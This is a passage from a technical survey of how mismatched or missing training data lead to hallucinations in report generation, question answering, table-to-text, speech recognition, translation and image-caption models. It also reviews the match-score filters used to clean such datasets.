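Radiologists often describe a chest X-ray by comparing it with the patient's previous one. A model that sees only the new image can learn to write that the heart is "unchanged", even though that image can't show whether it is. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 reports, for 18 words that tend to signal a comparison. About 76% of the reports contained at least one. This is an upper limit on the share that make comparisons, because the most common word, "change", also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes", which describe what is visible now.

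To remove the comparisons, they edited 103 reports by hand and used most of them to train a small language model that marks each word to keep or delete. The number of signal words in the full collection fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. They then retrained a report generator on the edited text. The generator builds its reports by selecting text from existing reports that best matches the image, so it can't select a comparison that has been removed from the collection.

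The output improved slightly. On a test set from which a radiologist and two medical students had removed the comparisons, the best score for similarity in meaning rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351, a relative gain of 2.6%. This test set favours a system that leaves out comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues say that the new reports contain far fewer false references to earlier scans, but their main measures are similarity scores, which do not count such references.

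Deleting words can also remove a finding, as when "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" became "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours". For the test set, the medical team replaced phrases such as "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state. A program given only the text cannot do this, because a stable heart may be normal or enlarged.

### Facts that a language model does not know

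A similar problem arises when a language model answers questions from memory. The input is only a question, so support for the answer has to come from what the model learned in pretraining. If the model never learned the fact, fine-tuning on a correct answer trains it to state something it cannot derive. In this research, hallucination means an error about the world, so the parallel with tables and images is only in how training causes the problem.

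Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They collected 170 of the model's answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of different kinds of facts and tested it on other questions. The table compares stopping training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with continuing to 50.

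| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known to the model | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Recalled only sometimes | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on facts it did not know, the model guessed badly about obscure subjects and also began to fail on questions it had reliably answered before. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that it learned to give answers its knowledge does not support. It also got worse, though less severely, at types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

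The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so it had learned few of them by the early stopping point. Removing the unknown facts from mixed datasets made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at early stopping and fell to 38.8% with long training. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on short answers.

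Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about some of these people before fine-tuning it. When all the fine-tuning examples about one attribute, such as university, were about people the model hadn't been taught about, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it already knew about. Accuracy on other attributes fell less.

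The overall share of unknown facts predicted the harm poorly. A small number of unknown facts did much more damage when they were the only examples of their attribute than when the data also included known examples of it. This resembles the effect of removing empty targets for silent clips. Part of the difference may arise simply because removing the known examples left the model with far fewer examples of that attribute.

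Dang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. Training on unknown facts reduced attention to the person's name, which is the only part of the question that identifies the answer. Training on a few known facts at the end restored much of this attention and reduced the errors. A model that cannot use the name to predict the target apparently learns to rely on the surrounding words, much as the biography model relies on the usual form of a biography.

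### When added facts are wanted

Despite their findings, Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may add information from outside the article if it is true and improves the summary. A good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and a summary for newcomers to a subject has to explain background that the article leaves out. They note that researchers disagree on whether true additions are acceptable.

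The easiest way to keep a summary strictly grounded is to copy from the source. *FEQA* (2020) observes that summarisers that only extract sentences are largely faithful for this reason, and that models make more errors as they reword more. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) gradually reduced how much models copied and found that factuality generally dropped, at a rate that depended partly on the training data. A developer who selects only for support from the source may therefore end up with summaries that are accurate but barely shorter or clearer than the article's own sentences.

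Maynez and colleagues measured a mild form of this loss. For each article, they took the summaries from their four models and kept the one that a separate model scored as most likely to be supported by the article. Compared with always using BertS2S, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5%, but lowered the overlap with the journalists' sentences from 38.4 to 35.9 on a version of ROUGE. Some of the lost overlap may have been unsupported detail the journalists added, so the drop may overstate the loss of quality.

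In question answering, too, a more cautious model can give fewer correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues took the half of the training answers that the model didn't know and replaced them with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and long training no longer reduced it. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, down from 43%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

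Additions are easiest to justify when the model has reliable information to draw on. Among the four summarisers, the pretrained one produced the most true additions, and today's models contain far more information than it did. A current model may well give a famous musician's birthplace correctly, but it has no comparable source for an obscure musician's birthplace or for what a patient's last X-ray looked like.

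Sometimes the missing information can be added to the input. Sharma and colleagues suggest handling names and places as a separate task that uses data stored with the image, such as where it was taken. Similarly, an X-ray model could be given the earlier scan, so that "unchanged" could be inferred by comparing the two.

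## How much hallucination has other causes?

Cleaning a dataset can remove only the hallucinations that mismatched pairs cause. To estimate how many would remain, researchers could remove the unsupported text from every target, train a model on the result and count its hallucinations. *ToTTo*, which pairs Wikipedia tables with sentences about them, came close to doing this.

### Clean targets

The team first collected sentences that seemed to describe a table, for instance because both contained the same number. Annotators highlighted the cells that supported each sentence and deleted every phrase the table did not support. They discarded about 30% of the pairs because the table supported no part of the sentence. The deletions changed 85% of the sentences and shortened the average sentence from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. In a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker, annotators deleted the claim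 that she had won a German under-23 title but kept the mention of her appearance at the 1995 World Championships.

Human judges then rated 500 outputs from each of the two best models. They judged 76.2% and 73.6% of these outputs faithful, compared with 93.6% of the annotators' sentences. In one example, Western Province lost a 1939 Currie Cup match 17–6, but a model wrote that it had won and that this was the first Currie Cup.

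About a quarter of the outputs were therefore unfaithful despite the cleaned targets. In XSum, where most targets contain unsupported details, the figure was 73% to 79%. A quarter is still a lot, and the tasks differ too much for the gap to measure the effect of cleaning.

Some of these errors could still come from mismatched text. The lower-scoring model was pretrained on Wikipedia, including the unrevised versions of the test sentences. On tables unlike those in the training set, 66.6% of its outputs were faithful, compared with 74.2% for the other model. But it did slightly better than the other model on familiar tables.

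The pairs were also less clean for the models than for the annotators, who saw whole tables. These models received only the highlighted cells, their headings and the titles. In a sample of 100 sentences, 13 required comparing rows, columns or cells. One said that a footballer had set "career highs", a claim that is unsupported for a model given only a single season's figures.

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, found similar gaps in ToTTo's tables about politics. One input included Eleanor Holmes Norton's name and her opponent's 7.54% share of the vote, but not Norton's own 90%. The language model Llama 2 13B gave Norton the 7.54% and made up 22.38% for her opponent. It got both figures right once the researchers added the missing cells.

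Corrections like this, along with splitting cells that contained several facts, reduced factual errors by 57% and 62% for two models trained on ToTTo, and by 52% and 76% for two Llama 2 models that had no such training. The corrected tables had already led to errors, so almost any change might have brought some improvement. Still, the Llama results show that a poor input can cause errors without any bad training pairs from the same dataset. Cleaning the training targets would not repair the tables that users supply later.

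### Errors that theory predicts on clean data

Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibrated language models must produce falsehoods even if their training text contains none. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to pieces of information match how often such information occurs in real text. The proof concerns arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

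New text keeps bringing new facts, so a calibrated model has to give some probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all of them are false. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often new text will contain an unseen fact. If no unseen statement is much more likely than the rest, then with a probability of at least 99%:

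hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 · (number of true facts / number of possible false ones) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and the last two terms are usually small. If half of the lunches in the training data occur only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports. The argument gives no reason to expect errors about facts that occur repeatedly or follow from rules, such as arithmetic.

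This first result covers only text written without a prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend it to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know":

error rate ≥ 2 · (rate of misjudging responses) − (most valid responses to any prompt / fewest wrong responses to any prompt) − miscalibration

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calculates how often a model misjudges responses by using the model's own probabilities to classify them as valid or wrong, in an equal mix of training responses and random errors. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates and no pattern to learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

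Training with log loss tends to make a model calibrated in the sense this theorem requires, because the loss is lower when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A program that looks up answers in a database and says "I don't know" when it finds none would avoid these errors, but it would not be calibrated.

The second theorem can also apply when a recording or an image replaces the prompt, but it then implies errors only where valid outputs are hard to distinguish from wrong ones. Mumbled speech may meet that condition, but silence has only one valid transcript, an empty one. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate relative to a given source, since one could check each output against the source and discard the bad ones.

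*Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework also counts anything the source of the training documents can produce as a fact, whether or not it is true. If that source includes subtitle credits over silence, a model that reproduces them is not hallucinating under this definition. The theorems therefore concern errors beyond those a model copies from its data. Kalai and colleagues treat copied errors as a separate factor, "garbage in, garbage out", and expect noisy data to raise the error rate further. Their bound is a minimum for certain kinds of question, so we cannot use it to work out what share of real hallucinations comes from bad pairs.

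Kalai and colleagues also explain why guessing survives later training. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. They suggest deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating this in the question, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points. Under the usual scoring, a developer who removed every bad pair could still bring back guessing by choosing the model that scores best.

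### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong beginnings

During training, a translation model predicts each word from the correct words before it, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, which may contain errors. Researchers call this difference exposure bias. A model trained only to continue from correct text may treat an error in its output as correct and continue from it.

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English translation systems on medical text. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1% to 2% on medical text and 33% to 35% on legal texts, computing texts, the Koran and subtitles. One system translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines".

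That warning looks like standard advice from a medicine leaflet. The model could easily have learned it from correctly matched pairs, because the German and English leaflets would both contain it. A stock phrase in the wrong place is therefore not proof of mismatched training data, and cleaning the data would not remove phrases like this one.

Wang and Sennrich tested the role of exposure bias by continuing training with a different objective. The model generated four candidate translations of each sentence, and training raised the probability of those closer to the human translation. This lowered the hallucination rate on unfamiliar text from 35% to 29% for one system and from 33% to 26% for another. Exposure bias may account for about a fifth of these hallucinations. The estimate is rough because the new objective also rewards whole translations instead of single words, and it may not remove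 the bias completely.

The models' probabilities suggest why a wrong beginning is so damaging. On unfamiliar text, the original system gave the correct translation a higher probability than a random medical sentence only for the first few words. After that, it gave the words of both about the same probability, so once it had started a medical sentence, its later predictions would do little to bring it back to the source.

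Hallucination in speech recognisers is also associated with unfamiliar inputs. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues tested 20 models in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) and found a correlation of 0.91 between hallucination rates and how much the test recordings differed from a collection of audiobooks. In a recording made in a home, Whisper large-v3 transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you." But Whisper learned from web audio, so distance from audiobooks is a poor measure of what is unfamiliar to it. Recordings unlike audiobooks are also often noisier, so noise may explain some of the correlation.

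Unfamiliarity does not always produce hallucinations, as Raunak and colleagues found with their model trained without added noise. But where it does, very strict filtering could do harm, because it might remove unusual inputs along with bad targets.

### Objects that usually appear together

Correct captions can teach a model that remote controls and televisions go together, and it may then report a television whenever it detects a remote control. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, looked for this kind of error with a test called POPEv2. They took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection widely used for training, covered one object in each with a black rectangle, and asked models whether the covered object was in the image.

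LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" for only 49% of the covered objects, and nine of the eleven models scored below 70%. Larger models were not reliably better, as the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 94.2% and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 64.2%. In a separate captioning example with a remote control, a bed and a person, the model gave higher scores to "TV" and "laptop" than to other absent objects that appear less often with the ones in the picture.

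Bad captions for these photographs do not seem to explain LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations. By an automatic count, its training captions contained almost no invented objects, but the captions it generated for the same images contained many. The model also did better on similar photographs that it had not been trained on. However, these captions were only part of its training data, so the comparison does not rule out an effect from noisier pairs earlier in training.

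The black rectangle complicates the test because it shows that something is hidden, and the surroundings may suggest what it is. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine deployed models on images edited so that an essential part of an object was missing. The models correctly reported the part as not visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of the images, compared with 97.6% for people. All nine were wrong on 73 of the 452 images.

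Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on LLaVA's internal activity. It could tell whether a dog was visible in the altered images with about 95% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 81% of the time. They conclude that the fault lies mainly in the last layer, which turns internal activity into word probabilities. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found a similar gap in Whisper between what it detects and what it writes. These findings show that the information is available inside the models, but they are weaker evidence about where the fault lies, because a classifier trained only to detect dogs has a much easier task than the model.

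Their remedy, Obliviate, retrains only the last layer. It compares the model's captions for its training images with the correct ones and collects the phrases that contain invented objects. Training then minimises:

loss = log loss on correct text + α · log p(invented phrases)

The second term makes the invented phrases less likely, and α controls how strongly. The table shows results for four of the seven models they treated.

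| Model | Covered objects correctly reported absent, before | After | Captions with invented objects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% | 84.2% | 46.7% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 65.8% | 70.4% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% | 91.6% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% | 90.4% | 15.4% | 15.2% |

For the largest model, answers about covered objects improved greatly, while captions hardly changed. Part of the gain may come from a weaker bias toward answering "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 73% of all questions before the treatment and 49% after it, and "yes" was the correct answer to 50%.

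Removing wrong captions would not break the association between remote controls and televisions. Breaking the association would take more photographs that show one without the other.

### How the recogniser is built

Whisper can draw on any part of the audio for each token, and the length of its text does not depend directly on how much speech there is. Two other designs, CTC and the transducer, work through the recording in order. A CTC model assigns each short slice of audio a token or a "blank", and software then merges repeated tokens and deletes the blanks. A transducer also takes its earlier tokens into account. Pauses in ordinary speech probably teach both designs to output blanks, and therefore no text, when nobody is speaking.

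Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024) say in *Less is More* that models designed like Whisper are known to produce text when the audio contains no speech. They trained a model of this type, Canary, mostly on established speech collections and their company's own recordings. On 48 hours of music and noise, Canary invented 95.6 characters per minute, compared with 114.8 for Whisper large-v3. If scraped subtitles were the main cause of invented text, we might expect a larger difference. But the company's recordings made up more than half of the data, and the paper does not describe them in detail.

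Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tested a CTC model and a transducer on about 10,000 recordings of degraded or accented speech. They used a language model to judge every transcript that shared no four-word sequence with the correct text. It identified fluent, invented text in 1 of 185 transcripts from the CTC model and 8 of 116 from the transducer. A check of other transcripts suggests that the transducer produced about 28 more cases, which would bring its rate to only 0.4% of all recordings. However, both models were trained largely on curated speech, so either the clean data or the models' design could explain the low rates.

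Direct comparisons of transducers with Whisper-type models are inconclusive. In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), a transducer had a word error rate of 12.2% in heavy noise and a Whisper-type model had 19.4%, but that measure counts both invented and misheard words. In the silence test of *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), three transducers had error scores between 73 and 212, compared with 42 for Whisper large-v3, but the scores do not show what the models wrote.

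Zolkepli provides the best evidence that architecture alone does not explain hallucination, because it compares models with the same architecture. Every original Whisper model wrote words for all 4,421 real recordings without speech, while a version retrained on other data did so for 8.5%. The architecture may make invented text possible, but the training data strongly affect how often it appears.

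### Missing images

Models that answer questions about images often fail in a similar way when there is no image. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered a question as if it had the right image when it had a blank or unrelated one. The rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4% after further training on correct pairs alone, even though accuracy on the right images improved from 49.0% to 56.2%. Every question in that training had an answer, so the model had no examples of declining to answer. The automatic judge tends to overcount these failures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

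Correct pairs can also teach a model to rely little on the image. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy without the images. They then trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist.

Other tests from 2026 give conflicting results for the same models. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced images with blank ones. Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. But when *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested models with no image at all, Qwen3-VL-32B declined none of the 1,300 questions. Gemma 4 31B declined 593 of the 600 questions about consistency and spatial relations, but only 21 of the 700 counting questions. In *Seeing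 without Looking* (2026), the Qwen3-VL models never chose an explicit "unknown" option when the image was missing.

The form of the question probably explains some of this. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, its failure rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. A model may also recognise a blank image as a problem more easily than a missing one. Whatever the exact rate, cleaning the existing pairs does not give a model examples of missing images.

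### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most direct test would be to train the same model on clean and noisy versions of one dataset. ToTTo would allow this because its annotation process produced both an original and a cleaned sentence for each table. Any extra errors from training on the original sentences would measure the effect of unsupported text, while errors that remained after training on the cleaned sentences would need another explanation. Dušek and colleagues made a similar comparison with restaurant descriptions, but nearly all the errors there were omissions.

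Experiments should also test each model on both familiar and unfamiliar tables, because the causes can work together. For example, an unusual recording may make a speech recogniser fall back on its language prior and output a subtitle credit it learned from the training data. Removing either the unfamiliar input or the mismatched training data might prevent this hallucination, so adding up their separate effects would count it twice.

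Researchers comparing speech models trained with and without subtitle credits should include a CTC model as well as one like Whisper. They would need two clean versions of the data, one that deletes the silent clips transcribed as credits and one that keeps those clips with empty transcripts, to separate the effect of the credits from that of the silence. To measure the effect of early errors in an output, they could supply the first few correct words and count how many hallucinations disappear.

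## How well does filtering by match scores work?

Datasets of a billion captions or a million hours of speech are too large for people to check, so developers use software to score how well each text matches its input, and discard the pairs with the worst scores. Models trained on the remaining pairs are usually more accurate. It is harder to tell whether they also produce fewer unsupported outputs, because most studies measure average accuracy and do not count such outputs.

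### Comparing transcripts

The most detailed evidence on speech comes from *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025), an open reconstruction of Whisper for English. The team started with 3 million hours of audio and its online transcripts, and reduced this to 1 million hours. To test each filter, they trained their smallest model, with 39 million parameters, on the data that filter kept and averaged the model's word error rate over 14 test sets. For the baseline, they removed only recordings whose speech or transcript was not in English.

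| Transcripts removed | Hours left | Share of baseline | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the language check | 2,010,447 | 100% | 37.2% |
| Mostly capitals or mostly lower case | 1,367,506 | 68.0% | 32.4% |
| Repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 60.1% | 22.7% |
| Repeated lines or mostly capitals | 1,139,722 | 56.7% | 21.9% |
| Repeated lines, mostly capitals or mostly lower case | 944,106 | 47.0% | 22.6% |
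| Too different from a machine transcript | 908,923 | 45.2% | 20.7% |

The repeated-line filter drops a transcript if any line is identical to the one before it, which is common in transcripts written by another speech recogniser. It doesn't use the audio, yet it lowered the error rate by 14.5 points, almost as much as the 16.5 points from comparing transcripts. One plausible reason is that repetition is consistent noise, so a model can learn to write lines twice, much as a translation system can learn to copy its input. Every extra word then counts as an error. This is a guess, because Ngo and colleagues do not break down the errors.

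The comparison filter calculated the word error rate between the uploaded transcript and a machine transcript of the same recording. It discarded whole transcripts with a rate above 0.5 and single segments with a rate above 0.7. The transcript check mainly finds unrelated text, while the segment check can keep the good parts of a transcript that is misaligned with the audio elsewhere.

A subtitle credit shows why both levels matter. In a film with 8,000 spoken words, a five-word credit changes the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the first check would miss it. But the credit may be the entire target for a segment of closing music. If the machine transcript of that segment is empty, all five words count as errors, the rate is 1.0, and the second check removes the segment. This works only if the recogniser outputs nothing over music, so Whisper large-v3 would be a poor choice.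 If it output the same credit, the error rate would be 0 and the second check would keep the segment.

Losing more than half of the data seems to have done little harm. When Ngo and colleagues trained a slightly larger model on different amounts of their final collection, 20 times as much data lowered the error rate by only 2.1 points. Their finished 39-million-parameter model, trained on data that had passed all the filters, had an error rate of 20.5%, barely below the 20.7% from transcript comparison alone. This suggests the filters largely remove the same transcripts.

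### Extra words and missing words

A single error rate does not distinguish a transcript that leaves words out from one that adds them, although only the second directly teaches a model to invent text. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILDES-Aligned*, set separate limits for a collection of recorded conversations between children and adults. They dropped a clip if either of these was true:

extra words in the machine transcript / words in the human transcript > 0.25

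words missing from the machine transcript / words in the human transcript > 0.25

Missing words suggest that the human transcript contains text the recording does not support, while extra words suggest that it omits some of the speech. A developer concerned mainly about hallucination could therefore be strict about missing words and more lenient about extra ones.

Neither limit covers substituted words. If the human transcript is "we saw a big dog" and the recogniser outputs "my train is late again", the pair has five substitutions but no extra or missing words, so it passes. This matters less here because the human transcripts were reliable and an earlier step had already matched them to the audio. Filtering scraped subtitles would also require a limit on substitutions.

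Much of the mismatch in this collection came from wrong timings rather than wrong words. Before filtering, Zheng and colleagues had four speech recognisers transcribe each recording, matched their words to the human transcript, and accepted a new timing when a majority agreed. A fifth recogniser, used to check the result, had an error rate of 63.7% with the original timings and 48.5% with the new ones, which covered 413 of the 606 hours. Clips from an existing tool that keeps only confident matches had a similar error rate, 49.7%, but the tool kept only 168 hours. Repairing pairs can save data that a filter would discard, although part of the improvement came from merging very short clips.

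The stricter selection was also less useful for training. Whisper's error rate on four other collections of children's speech fell by an average of 12.4% in relative terms after training on the 168 hours, compared with 19.5% after training on the 283 hours that passed the filters of Zheng and colleagues. However, the error rate on one of the four collections rose from 16.3% to 18.3%.

### Alignment and speaking rate

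Forced alignment is another way to check a transcript. The software assumes that someone spoke the text, finds the most likely position in the audio for each sound, and reports how well the sounds fit. A common score is the average log-probability over the short slices of audio:

score = (1 / number of slices) · sum of log p(sound assigned to the slice | audio)

The software only has to score how well the given words fit the audio, not determine what the speaker said. But it has to match every word to some part of the recording, including words nobody spoke. A credit matched to closing music should get a very low score, but one invented name in a long, otherwise correct sentence hardly changes the sentence's average score.

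Zheng and colleagues note that standard aligners drift on long, noisy recordings. In their check with the fifth recogniser, two versions of the usual aligner for such conversations lowered the error rate from 63.7% to only 62.3% and 60.9%, respectively. A poor alignment score can therefore reflect a failure of the aligner rather than an error in the text.

Scores also differ between languages and recording conditions. Petrocheilos and colleagues set their limit by comparison with clean recordings of people reading aloud, using a score for which higher means a worse fit:

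limit = 1.5 · the value that 95% of clean recordings in the same language stay below

The simplest check is the speaking rate, which requires no model. Five words in 30 seconds (10 words per minute) is implausibly slow for ordinary speech, and 120 words in ten seconds (720 per minute) is implausibly fast. The first might be a credit over music, and the second a transcript paired with too little audio. Since languages differ in how much text a second of speech produces, *OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) removed pairs whose ratio of audio to text was more than three standard deviations from the average for their language. Checking the speaking rate does not catch an unrelated transcript of normal length.

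A minimum speaking rate can seriously worsen a model's behaviour on silence, because it also removes silent clips with an empty target. In the earlier example with 90,000 empty clips, suppose a filter removes all of them and 90% of the credits. The dataset is cleaner overall, but the remaining credits are now the only targets for silence, so the probability of a credit on a silent clip rises from 10% to 100%.

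### Scoring sentence pairs

Translation filters often compare the sentence vectors that models such as LASER produce. The basic score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

A fixed threshold on this score works badly because some sentences are close to many others. Mikel Artetxe and Holger Schwenk proposed dividing the cosine by how close the two sentences are to their neighbours:

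margin(*x*, *y*) = cos(*x*, *y*) / [½ · (average cosine of *x* with its *k* nearest sentences in the other language) + ½ · (average cosine of *y* with its *k* nearest)]

Suppose "He was born in 1950" has a cosine of 0.90 with a German sentence that gives the year as 1951. Thousands of sentences state a birth year, so if the neighbours average 0.88, the margin is only 1.02. A sentence on an unusual subject might have a cosine of 0.80 with its correct translation and average 0.60 with its neighbours, for a margin of 1.33. The margin ranks this correct pair above the wrong one, even though its cosine is lower. But the correct translation of the birth-year sentence might have a cosine of 0.93 and a margin of only 1.06, so a strict threshold would remove both the correct and the wrong translation.

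WikiMatrix used this margin, but the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues still found many wrong translations in it. The nearest candidate can stand out from the rest even when no true translation exists.

Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt's dual conditional cross-entropy (2018) uses translation models instead. One model translates in each direction, and both learn from clean data. For a candidate pair, H(*y* | *x*) is the first model's average log loss per word on *y* given *x*, and H(*x* | *y*) is the second model's on *x* given *y*. The score is:

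score = exp(−[ |H(*y* | *x*) − H(*x* | *y*)| + ½ · (H(*y* | *x*) + H(*x* | *y*)) ])

The second term in the brackets is large when both models assign the pair a low probability. The first is large when their losses differ, which tends to happen when one sentence contains information the other lacks. If both losses are 2.0, the score is 0.135. If *y* has an added clause that raises its loss to 4.0, the score falls to 0.007, so the method is well suited to filtering out partly unsupported pairs.

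The match score is less sensitive to a single wrong detail. In a 20-word sentence, a wrong year might raise the loss on one word from 1 to 9, which adds 0.4 to the average loss per word. If this happens in both translation directions, the score falls only from 0.135 to 0.091. A correct but unusually worded translation could easily score the same.

Newer filters often use models trained to predict how people would rate a translation, or scores from a large language model. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) filters pairs with CometKiwi, a model of the first type, and *MERIT* (2026) combines language-model scores with simpler checks of length, punctuation and digits. A digit check could catch a wrong year that barely changes the other scores. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) compares scorers across many languages but does not train a translation system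 on the pairs they select, so it doesn't show whether better scorers lead to better systems.

Two filters can score sentence pairs similarly and still lead to translations of different quality. *A comparison of data filtering techniques for English-Polish LLM-based machine translation* (2025) tested filters on biomedical text. Training on the 60% of pairs that LASER, a sentence-vector model, scored highest gave better translations than training on all of them. Selecting by LaBSE, another such model, gave worse translations than selecting at random, even though the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.81.

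### Scoring images and captions

The usual score for an image and its caption is CLIP similarity, the cosine similarity between an image vector and a text vector. LAION's builders used this score. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a cut-off of 0.3. The method is appealing because it works on very large datasets. LAION-5B contains 5.85 billion pairs, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

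CLIP similarity is good at finding captions that belong to a different picture. It is probably much worse at finding unsupported details in a caption that otherwise fits. If "Actors attend the premiere" fits a picture, adding a date and a town to the caption would change its score little.

Match scores are also high for pairs that match only because the caption is printed in the image, as on a book cover. To find these pairs, Maini and colleagues cover any writing with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, then calculate the score again. A book cover's score might fall from 0.33 to 0.18, while the score of a dog photograph with a small watermark might fall only from 0.31 to 0.30. Their filter, T-MARS, drops the first pair and keeps the second, with its writing restored. Models trained on the pairs it kept did about 2% better on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs,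 than models trained without any images that contained writing.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) made image filters easier to compare by fixing everything except the data. Participants choose image-text pairs from a pool of up to 12.8 billion, train a CLIP model with a set design and amount of compute, and test it on 38 tasks. At the largest scale, the best of the original filters kept 1.4 billion pairs and raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points over the unfiltered pool. The resulting model reached 79.2%, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP trained with the same compute.

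Fang and colleagues then trained models specifically for filtering. They found that a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how well it filtered. A model with accuracy 30% below that of OpenAI's CLIP could select equally good data. The quality of the filter's training pairs mattered much more. When they replaced even a small part of a clean training set with unfiltered web pairs, the resulting filter selected data only slightly better than unfiltered data. A good match filter therefore depends on training pairs that already match. For their best version, they used 357 million images with human-verified captions and kept the top 15% of the DataComp pool. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%.

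Their filter remained a standard choice two years later. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) adopted a dataset built with it, and *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses it as the strongest existing baseline. That paper's classifier learns from synthetic examples of good and bad pairs, and it improved CLIP's ability to find captions for images and images for captions. Even the plain threshold is hard to beat. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025), a new measure of how informative each text is did not surpass it.

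In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write a filter, train a model on the filtered data and revise the filter over ten rounds. On the smallest DataComp task, the agent's filter clearly beat the strongest existing baseline, which keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. The agent could see the test scores after each round, so it was optimising directly for accuracy on the test tasks.

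### Better accuracy without better matches

A filter can raise these scores without removing mismatched pairs. Fang and colleagues also tried filters that use only the images and keep those similar to images in a chosen collection. The table shows how models performed after training on the pairs each filter selected from a pool of 128 million.

| Filter | Uses the caption | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
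|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Keeps images like those in Conceptual 12M | No | 21.8% | 27.6% |
| Keeps images like those in ImageNet | No | 26.6% | 29.5% |
| CLIP model trained on Conceptual 12M | Yes | 28.9% | 33.5% |

Choosing images that resembled ImageNet gave 80% of the CLIP filter's improvement on ImageNet and about half of its improvement on average. Such images may also have better captions, so choosing them could have removed some mismatched pairs indirectly. Still, much of the gain seems to come from training on pictures similar to the test pictures.

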